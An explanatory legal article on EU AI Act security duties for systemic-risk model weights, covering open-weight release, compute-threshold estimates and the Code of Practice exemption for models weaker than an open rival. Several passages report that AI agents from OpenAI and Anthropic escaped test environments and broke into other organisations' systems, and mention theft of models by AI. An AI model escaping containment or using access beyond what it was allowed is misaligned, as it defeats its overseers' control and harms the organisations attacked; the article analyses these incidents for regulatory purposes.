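# Security duties for AI model weights under EU law when a systemic-risk model is released openly or fine-tuned by others

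## The duty to protect a model and the freedom to publish it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The most capable of these are systemic-risk models, and their providers have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

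One of the extra duties is to protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. Yet the Act contains no general ban on the same provider publishing the model's weights for anyone to download. The duty and the freedom seem hard to reconcile, because a company could spend a year and a great deal of money protecting the weights from theft and then release them to everyone.

### Weights and open weights

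A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights, a description of the model's architecture and enough hardware can run the model. A model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it takes far more hardware than storing it, but anyone with the money can rent that hardware.

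Customers of many commercial models send text to the provider's servers and get text back, so the provider can log what they do, filter requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data of their own choosing. Fine-tuning can give a model new skills or remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. A company that loses its weights has no remedy comparable to changing a lost password.

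An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of its licence or how much the developer discloses about the training data. Its release is irreversible because people make copies. The provider can delete the original files to stop new downloads from that page, but it cannot delete copies on private drives and other websites, or versions that people have modified. A licence can prohibit harmful uses, but to enforce it the provider has to find the offender and persuade a court. The provider of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw for every user at once, while the provider of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

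### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1) imposes four duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, placing on the market or use. They must report serious incidents. Point (d), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, also requires them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

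Point (d) requires the provider to keep both the model and the machines that hold it adequately secure. It does not define "adequate", list the attackers to defend against or mention weights. It also makes no exception for a model that the provider intends to publish, and sets no end date for the duty.

Most of the detail is in the recitals, the numbered explanations that come before a regulation's articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. *Recital 115* on the European Commission's site lists the threats as accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It includes weights, along with algorithms, servers and data sets, among the things a provider could secure, and its suggested measures range from security policies to physical access controls. Under *Recital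 114*, on the same site, the duty is the same whether the provider offers the model on its own or embeds it in a product.

Nearly all the listed threats, including accidental leaks and theft, happen against the provider's will. A release is "unauthorised" only if the person entitled to authorise it did not do so. A provider that deliberately publishes its weights is therefore not causing a leak, a theft or an unauthorised release. On this reading, the duty protects the provider's control over the model, and publishing is one way to exercise that control.

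This removes the contradiction but leaves a harder problem. Recital 115 ties the protection to systemic risks from malicious use, and a criminal can do as much harm with downloaded weights as with stolen ones. The difference is that a provider must evaluate the model and control its risks before deliberately releasing it. The other points of Article 55(1) require both steps, and Recital 114 specifically calls for the evaluations before the model is first placed on the market. Theft bypasses these steps, so the thief may get a model that nobody has finished testing, or one that the provider tested and judged too dangerous to publish.

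This explanation does not fit one item on the list, the circumvention of safety measures. Once weights are public, fine-tuning makes such circumvention possible, and the provider can do little to prevent it. Recital 115 qualifies the protection with the words "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", and a provider could argue that protecting the weights stops being appropriate once everyone has them. That argument is sensible, but the qualifying words are in the recital, not in Article 55(1)(d).

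The freedom to publish follows from the European Commission's *Article 53*, which covers general-purpose models of every size. It exempts providers from two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make public its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not extend to systemic-risk models. This exclusion would be pointless if nobody could lawfully release a systemic-risk model in this way, so the Act must allow it. Providers who do so must still meet both documentation duties, as well as the security duty, which has no open-source exemption.

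### The legal force of the Act, the Code and the guidelines

The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and a provider who breaks it can be fined. Two further texts explain how to comply with it, but neither has the same legal force.

The first is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Only one of the code's three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55, and that chapter is relevant only to the few providers of systemic-risk models.

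Signing the Code does not certify compliance. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows one gets a "presumption of conformity". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed the same presumption to the Code, giving it more weight than Article 55(2) does.

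Signatories get a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code says the Commission will focus on whether they adhere to it. The FAQ also allows them some time, using the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter as an example. If a signatory has not fully implemented these measures immediately after signing, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, will not necessarily treat the commitment as broken. The reason given was that the Code had only just been published, which is a much weaker reason at the end of 2026.

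The second text is the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on who the rules for general-purpose models cover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, they explain who counts as a provider, what counts as placing a model on the market, and when someone who fine-tunes another company's model also becomes a provider. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts; the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say. But the Commission also enforces the rules, so a provider who departs from its interpretation should be ready to defend that choice.

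### Who signed, and what the others must show

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 signatories of the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, put the first group of signatories at about 26 companies. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but it is unclear whether withdrawals explain the difference.

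Several of these companies are small and do not build systemic-risk models. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for them, and a provider that signs it anyway is expected to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The most important signatories for the security duty are therefore the large developers. Mistral, the French company that has published the weights of many of its models, has signed the chapter. So has xAI, which criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", TechInformed reported.

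Meta, known in this field for its open-weight Llama models, has not signed the Code. In 2025 it argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was heading down the wrong path. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories or the list of September 2026, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all well-known publishers of open weights, are also missing. The European Commission maintains that most of the relevant providers have signed, which is a fair description for closed models, but the gaps are much larger among companies that publish weights.

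Under the Code of Practice, security controls apply until the provider releases the model publicly or decommissions it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories can rely on that end point. A provider outside the Code has only Article 55(1)(d), which states no end point, and has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

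Article 55(2) calls this demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to the FAQ on signing the Code, a non-signatory is expected to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The FAQ suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with the Code's, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The AI Office may also send non-signatories more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, at any stage of a model's life.

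### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers extend to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. They therefore cover Meta and the Chinese developers, whether or not those companies have signed the Code of Practice.

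The Commission can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex covers the access a provider must then give, which may include source code. The Commission can also request measures from a provider. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as including a demand that a provider comply with its obligations. However, point (a) of the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, and does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duty. If a provider guards its weights badly, the Commission would have to use point (b), which requires an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk, or point (c), under which it can have a model restricted, withdrawn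 or recalled. It is doubtful that a recall could achieve much once the weights are public.

Fines do not depend on that route. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, or fails to supply requested information properly, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small laboratory that publishes a very capable model faces a larger maximum fine relative to its turnover than a large technology company does.

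The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it had demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen wanted to be sure that the laboratories protect both their models and the physical infrastructure, both of which Article 55(1)(d) covers. Virkkunen said the main point was how they reduce the risk that humans or AI steal the model. Theft by AI goes beyond the usual picture of a spy or a criminal gang, but it fits the law, because Recital 115 covers model theft without specifying the thief.

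Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request. It is therefore unknown whether the Commission has yet asked any publisher of open weights how it guards a model before release.

Later requests arose instead from incidents over the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked for more information in November, including how they had changed their security practices in response. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, which argued that the most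 demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to verify. The argument is fairly strong for security, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. They had not opened by 6 December, when The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

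These cases involve escaped agents, and nobody has accused either company of losing its weights, but they raise a legal question that also matters for weights. The Act exempts research activities, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing. If it does not, a model that its provider plans to publish might fall outside the security duty for much of the time when its weights are still secret and worth stealing. However, Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and a provider can hardly manage those if its duties begin only on release.

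## Working out whether an open model is covered, and from when

The security duty in Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models, so a provider who plans to publish weights must first work out whether the model is one. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

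### Estimating the training compute

Providers may choose their own method of estimating compute if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed it actually used. It can also count operations from the model's architecture, which outsiders can do too if the developer has published a few numbers. For a large dense language model, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or part of a word), the approximation is:

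C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The model uses about two to make a prediction, and the training algorithm uses about four to work out how to change each parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the threshold, so a 30% error in the estimate would not change whether the model exceeds it.

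Many of the best-known open models since then use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The Commission offers the 6 × P × D formula only for dense models. Its general rule is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. A pass through a mixture-of-experts model uses only the active parameters, so P should be the number of active parameters.

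That choice can decide whether a model is covered. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for each token, and its training set had 28.5 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the threshold, while counting all of them gives 1.3 × 10^26, nearly thirteen times the threshold. The table uses active parameter counts and the developers' published figures.

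| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion of about 1 trillion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | No |
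| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion of 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | No |

Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by training the earlier Kimi K2 on roughly as much data again. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the figure for Kimi K2.5 includes both rounds of training.

On these estimates, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two of the leading open models of early 2026, fall below the threshold, so their providers have no duty to secure the weights under the presumption. The estimates are minimums, however, because the formula covers only the main training on the developer's data. The European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. GLM-5 would need nearly 50% more compute than estimated to reach the threshold.

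Newer models may have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters reaches it after training on about 33 trillion tokens, not much more than GLM-5's training set. An open model from late 2026 therefore needs its own estimate, and outsiders can only guess at its training compute if the developer has not published the token count.

Some compute does not count, such as that used for safety evaluations and failed experiments. The most important exclusion for open models concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger "parent" model. The compute that went into the parent is excluded, so a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability while its own total stays far below the threshold.

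### Designating a model below the threshold

The compute figure only creates a presumption. Under the wording of Article 51, a model trained with less compute is still a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But unless the Commission adopts further benchmarks, the guidelines require the provider of such a model to notify only if the model is a heavily modified version of a systemic-risk model. A provider below the threshold is therefore likely to wait for the Commission to designate its model.

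The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. A popular open model could meet all of these, but evidence about users is usually available only after release. The duties of a designated model begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the weights may have been public for months by then. Designation would still bring the other duties in Article 55, but it would come too late to keep those weights secret. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and has to give new reasons.

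### Notifying the Commission and contesting the status

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. Providers reserve compute for large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify then, months before it has a finished model to publish. If the estimate is below that, the provider has to keep counting, because later training adds to the total.

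The provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a level of capability that changes over time. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier in 2024 but is far behind it at the end of 2026, so Meta would now have a good argument that it poses no systemic risk.

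The Commission does not accept that a model leaves the systemic-risk class because its provider has used safeguards to reduce the risks or plans to do so. This rule is especially sensible for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove many of those safeguards.

The duties still apply while a provider contests a model's systemic-risk status. If the European Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's FAQ on the guidelines. A provider that guards its weights loosely while it waits for an answer therefore takes a legal risk as well as a practical one. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine it and designate the model, and the duties again date back to when the model met the threshold.

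### What an open-source licence changes

An open-source licence does not affect the security duty, but it can reduce the paperwork required for a smaller model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. All four models in the table meet that test.

The exemption in Article 53(2) removes two documentation duties, and the one in Article 54(6) removes the duty of non-EU providers to appoint an EU representative. Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because published weights reveal little about either.

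To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must also let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. The Llama 3.1 licence fails on the last point, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask Meta for separate permission. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to distribute modified versions under the same terms. It may also place proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety.

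The model must be free in practice as well. The Commission regards it as monetised if the provider:

- charges commercial users while academics pay nothing;
- makes users buy support before they can have the model;
- hosts it only on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertising;
- collects personal data in return for access, except strictly for security.

A company can give away the weights and charge for support or premium versions, as long as buying them is optional.

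The exemptions exist because an open release already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to secure. But *Recital 104* of the AI Act states that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse the provider of a systemic-risk model from its obligations. The distinction makes sense because publishing details of the architecture helps customers build on the model but does not prevent criminals from misusing it.

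### Why the starting date matters so much for an open release

A model is placed on the market when someone first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. Uploading weights to a public repository counts, and the developer is the provider even if another company runs the repository. Under the Code, the security measures stop applying once the weights are published.

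The security duty's starting date determines whether it requires anything of a developer who goes straight from training to open release. Suppose a developer starts its main training run in January, finishes in May, tests the model until September and then uploads the weights. The duty lasts eight months if it begins with the training run, but ends as soon as it starts if it begins when the model is placed on the market.

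A developer that releases a model in stages gains less from the argument. If it sells access through its own servers from June and publishes the weights in September, the model is on the market from June, and the weights need protection for at least three months on either reading.

Developers outside the EU can also try to stay out of the EU market. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes distribution and use in the EU, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product for the EU as the model's provider. It is uncertain whether a licence clause would be enough when anyone in the EU can download the weights.

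### The case for starting at market placement

The Act's articles strongly support this reading. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers who place general-purpose models on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before that point from the Act. Under Recital 97, the obligations for providers should apply once the models are on the market.

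It also fits the kind of law the Act is. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as product legislation. Such laws usually impose duties once a product reaches customers. Gori also considered it unsettled what powers the AI Office has over a model before its release.

### The case for starting with the training run

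Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. Recital 115 also uses the term "lifecycle" for security, but adds "if appropriate".

The best evidence for this reading is also in the articles. Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts, so the Act must impose at least one duty before the model is on the market. According to Lexis+, a legal research service, the Commission acknowledges this for notification and some other duties in a question-and-answer document. Article 55(1)(b) also supports this reading because it refers to risks from development.

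Both sides can quote Recital 97. It exempts some purely internal uses of a model but says that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The next sentence repeats that the definition does not cover models used solely for research and development before they reach the market. A provider could also reply that the word "relevant" does not settle which obligations apply before release.

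The Commission is not entirely consistent about the starting point. The lifecycle begins on the first day of the main training run, but under the FAQ, the duties of a provider whose rebuttal fails start when the model meets the compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed that threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. The difference matters little for security, because weights from so early in a run are much less useful to a thief than the finished ones.

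### How far back the duties reach

Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes two questions in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*: whether the Act covers models that a company only ever uses internally, and what duties a provider has before releasing a model that the Act does cover. Pistillo cites the lifecycle wording in the Act and the Code on the second question. The second question applies to a model that its developer intends to publish, because the model will eventually reach the market.

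A developer can meet many of its duties shortly before release, for example by evaluating the finished model and writing the documentation then, but it cannot protect weights that have already been copied. If the theft leads the developer to cancel the release, it never places the model on the market. A security duty that starts only on placement would then never have applied, although model theft is one of the threats listed in Recital 115.

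This is a good reason to prefer the earlier start, but not a decisive one, because a recital cannot override an article and the exclusions for research and development are in the articles. The earlier start fits Articles 52 and 55 better, while the later one fits Articles 2 and 3 better, and only the Court of Justice can decide between them.

A developer may also place a model on the market earlier than it intends. The European Commission treats internal use as doing so if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo goes further, relying on the rule in Recital 97 that a model is on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. On this argument, building a model into a tool that only employees use could be enough. Developers use models internally before release, and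 OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months. If the argument is right, a laboratory whose staff write code with its next open model could have to secure the weights from the day they start.

The argument is weaker for a laboratory with no staff in Europe, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU. This limits the argument's effect on Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open models.

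The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly and gives the examples of models that researchers train to study a particular failure or to understand how a network computes. A model that its developer plans to publish for general use would rarely qualify, since research is not its only purpose.

### The 2026 debate over internal models

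The agent escapes of summer 2026 made this a practical question. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, found that a research model used only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites this finding and argues that companies cannot assume their in-house models fall outside the Act.

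Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). He said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests.

The Commission has given two rather different answers. In September it told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. In October an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but made an exception for a model that escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the Commission's comparison of such a model to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

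The two answers are compatible if the duty exists throughout development but the Commission acts only after something has gone wrong. For weights, this would mean the Commission leaves a developer's security alone before release but may act if someone steals the model and uses it in the EU. Applying the official's statement to theft is a guess, because the official was talking about agents. However, the Commission is already asking about the testing phase. Constantin reported that its first information requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

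Signatories of the Code will find it harder to argue that their duties begin only when a model is placed on the market. The Code's text, as Pistillo quotes it, calls for appropriate measures along the entire lifecycle, expressly including development before a model is on the market. This applies to any systemic-risk model that Mistral, a signatory, releases openly. Non-signatories such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can still argue that their duties begin at market placement.

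### Models already on the market in August 2025

Providers of models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline does little to protect Llama's weights, which anyone has been able to download since July 2024, but it still matters for Meta's other duties.

The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to a model's whole lifecycle and treats further training by the same provider as part of the same model. A provider that placed a systemic-risk model on the market in early 2025, trained it further and published the improved weights in 2026 could therefore claim that deadline, even though the new weights were secret until then. A model first placed on the market after 2 August 2025 gets no such delay.

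## When the Code lifts the security duty

In Commitment 6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to protect their systemic-risk models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. This promise has two limits. Signatories do not have to protect a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that is publicly available for download. For other models, they must keep security measures in place until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted.

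The security commitment in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), proposed four months before the final version, did not include the comparison exemption. It covered "unreleased model weights", so it already implied that protection ended on release. The drafters did not explain in the final Code why they added the exemption.

The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on either sentence. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the drafters, reproduces a statement in which the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs asked the AI Office for ongoing guidance on compliance. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, but the reported topics of its last two known meetings did not include either sentence (CADE, *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful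 manipulation*, on the third meeting; CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, on the fourth, in July 2026). A signatory that wants to use either sentence therefore has to interpret it without guidance, and the AI Office may disagree with that interpretation.

### Which open models count

The Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and Commitment 6 uses that word for both the provider's model and the open model it is compared with. On a literal reading, the open model must therefore be a systemic-risk model too. The Code uses wider language elsewhere to include other models, as in the glossary's definition of a "similar model", which covers models "with or without systemic risk".

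The open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold based on their developers' published figures, so a signatory could use them for comparison only if they had systemic-risk status because of their capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, also an open model, is above the threshold, but it would stop qualifying as a comparison if Meta persuaded the Commission that it no longer poses a systemic risk.

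A provider could argue that any open general-purpose model should count, because a criminal who can choose between stealing one model and downloading another has no reason to care about their legal status. But the AI Office would have to set aside a defined term to accept that argument, and the literal rule is less harsh than it looks. If the open model matches the most advanced models, it has systemic-risk status under Article 51 regardless of its training compute. If it does not, the signatory's weaker model is not among the most advanced either, and the signatory can contest its own model's status instead.

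### What a model must be inferior in

Commitment 6 does not specify how to compare two models that have different strengths. There are at least three plausible readings.

The strictest reading is that the open model must be better at everything. This fits the Code's use of the plural "capabilities" without qualification, but the exemption would then almost never apply. A model that was worse than the open model at every dangerous skill would still need protection if it translated Maltese slightly better, even though nobody would steal it for that reason.

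Another possibility is to compare the models' overall capability, which is what people usually mean by "less capable". This is also the easiest test to apply, because general benchmark scores for open models are widely available. However, a model can be mediocre overall and still be unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and an overall test would leave it unprotected.

The third approach is to compare the models risk by risk. The Code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks:

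- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

A provider may also identify other risks itself. On this reading, a model is exempt only if an open model surpasses it in the capabilities behind each relevant risk. Other abilities, such as translation, would not matter unless they contributed to one of those risks.

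The risk-by-risk reading is the most convincing, although no official source confirms it. Under its recitals, the Code should be interpreted in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concerns a different commitment, but its method is useful here. It considers a provision's ordinary wording, surrounding text and purpose, along with proportionality and the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. The wording of Commitment 6 permits all three readings, but its purpose counts against the overall test, and the need for a practical effect counts against the strictest reading.

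The main drawback of the risk-by-risk reading is that a provider would have to test the dangerous capabilities of both its own model and an open one. Tests for loss of control or manipulation are also harder to design than tests of general knowledge.

Under the Code's wording, a provider cannot qualify for the exemption by pointing to one open model that is better than its own at cyberattacks and another that is better at biology, because "at least one model" has to be superior by itself. This is stricter than the purpose requires, since a criminal could download both. The wording also doesn't allow a model to be exempt for biology but not for cyberattacks, because the exemption lifts the whole commitment or none of it, and anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities.

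### An invented example

Suppose a developer is training a new model and compares it with the best open rival. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater capability. The differences are larger than the measurement error. The second version of the new model is what the developer would get by removing hazardous cyber and biology material from the training data. The last three columns give the result for the new model under each reading.

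| Model | General ability | Cyber | Biology | Better at everything | On the whole | Risk by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rival | 70 | 60 | 50 | | | |
| New model | 66 | 64 | 43 | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| New model, filtered data | 74 | 52 | 38 | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |

The unfiltered model has a lower general score than the open rival, so the overall test would exempt it, even though it is better at cyberattacks and a thief would gain a capability that nobody can download. The filtered model is more capable than the open rival at ordinary work but less useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so only the risk-by-risk reading exempts it. A real comparison would also have to cover loss of control and manipulation, which the example leaves out.

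The result of the overall test also depends on which scores the developer uses. The table is based on the general-ability score. If the developer averaged all three scores, the filtered model would get about 55 against the rival's 60 and become exempt. Commitment 6 doesn't specify which tests to include or how to weight them, so a provider could choose the index that gives the result it wants.

### Equal capability and the Appendix 2 test

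A new model that only ties with the open rival does not qualify for the comparison exemption, because the exemption requires it to be inferior. If both models scored 60 in cyber, the new model would still need protection under the risk-by-risk reading. This is slightly odd, since a thief would gain no more from stealing the new model than from downloading the open one for free.

The Code does accept equal scores in another rule, but for a different purpose. Appendix 2 describes a "similarly safe or safer model", which a signatory compares with a "safe reference model" for one systemic risk at a time. The compared model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard a small increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.

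The Appendix 2 test also requires that the signatory foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm, and know of no difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Either the reference model was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

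Passing this test reduces several other requirements, such as independent external evaluation for the risk in question, but it does not remove the security duty. An open model can support the comparison exemption even if nobody has assessed its safety. This makes sense for a duty that guards against theft, because a thief can remove many safeguards from stolen weights and mainly cares about what the model can do.

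In Zacherl's web edition, the Appendix 2 benchmarks must measure both general and risk-specific capabilities. The official PDF, which prevails according to Zacherl's site, requires only "relevant" benchmarks. The web wording may be left over from an earlier draft, so it is only weak evidence for the risk-by-risk reading.

Unlike Appendix 2, Commitment 6 does not require a safety margin for uncertain measurements. If a model scores 59 and its open rival 60, with an error of two points either way, the provider does not know which is better. The cautious interpretation is to treat them as tied and keep the protection.

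A signatory should also keep a record of the comparison. The Model Report must include a justification for any use of the Appendix 2 test, but the Code has no matching rule for the comparison exemption. Signatories must still keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk so that they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code.

### Versions without safeguards

A provider usually has several versions of a model. The public version may refuse dangerous requests, while a version used for testing answers everything. The Code's glossary specifies that comparisons under Commitment 6 concern a single model version, so a provider cannot exempt all its versions by showing that the public one is weak.

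Suppose the new model from the example has a guarded version that refuses most questions about hacking and so scores only 20 in cyber. With 66 in general ability and 43 in biology, this version appears inferior to the open rival on all three scores. But the unguarded version scores 64 in cyber, so it is not exempt under the risk-by-risk reading.

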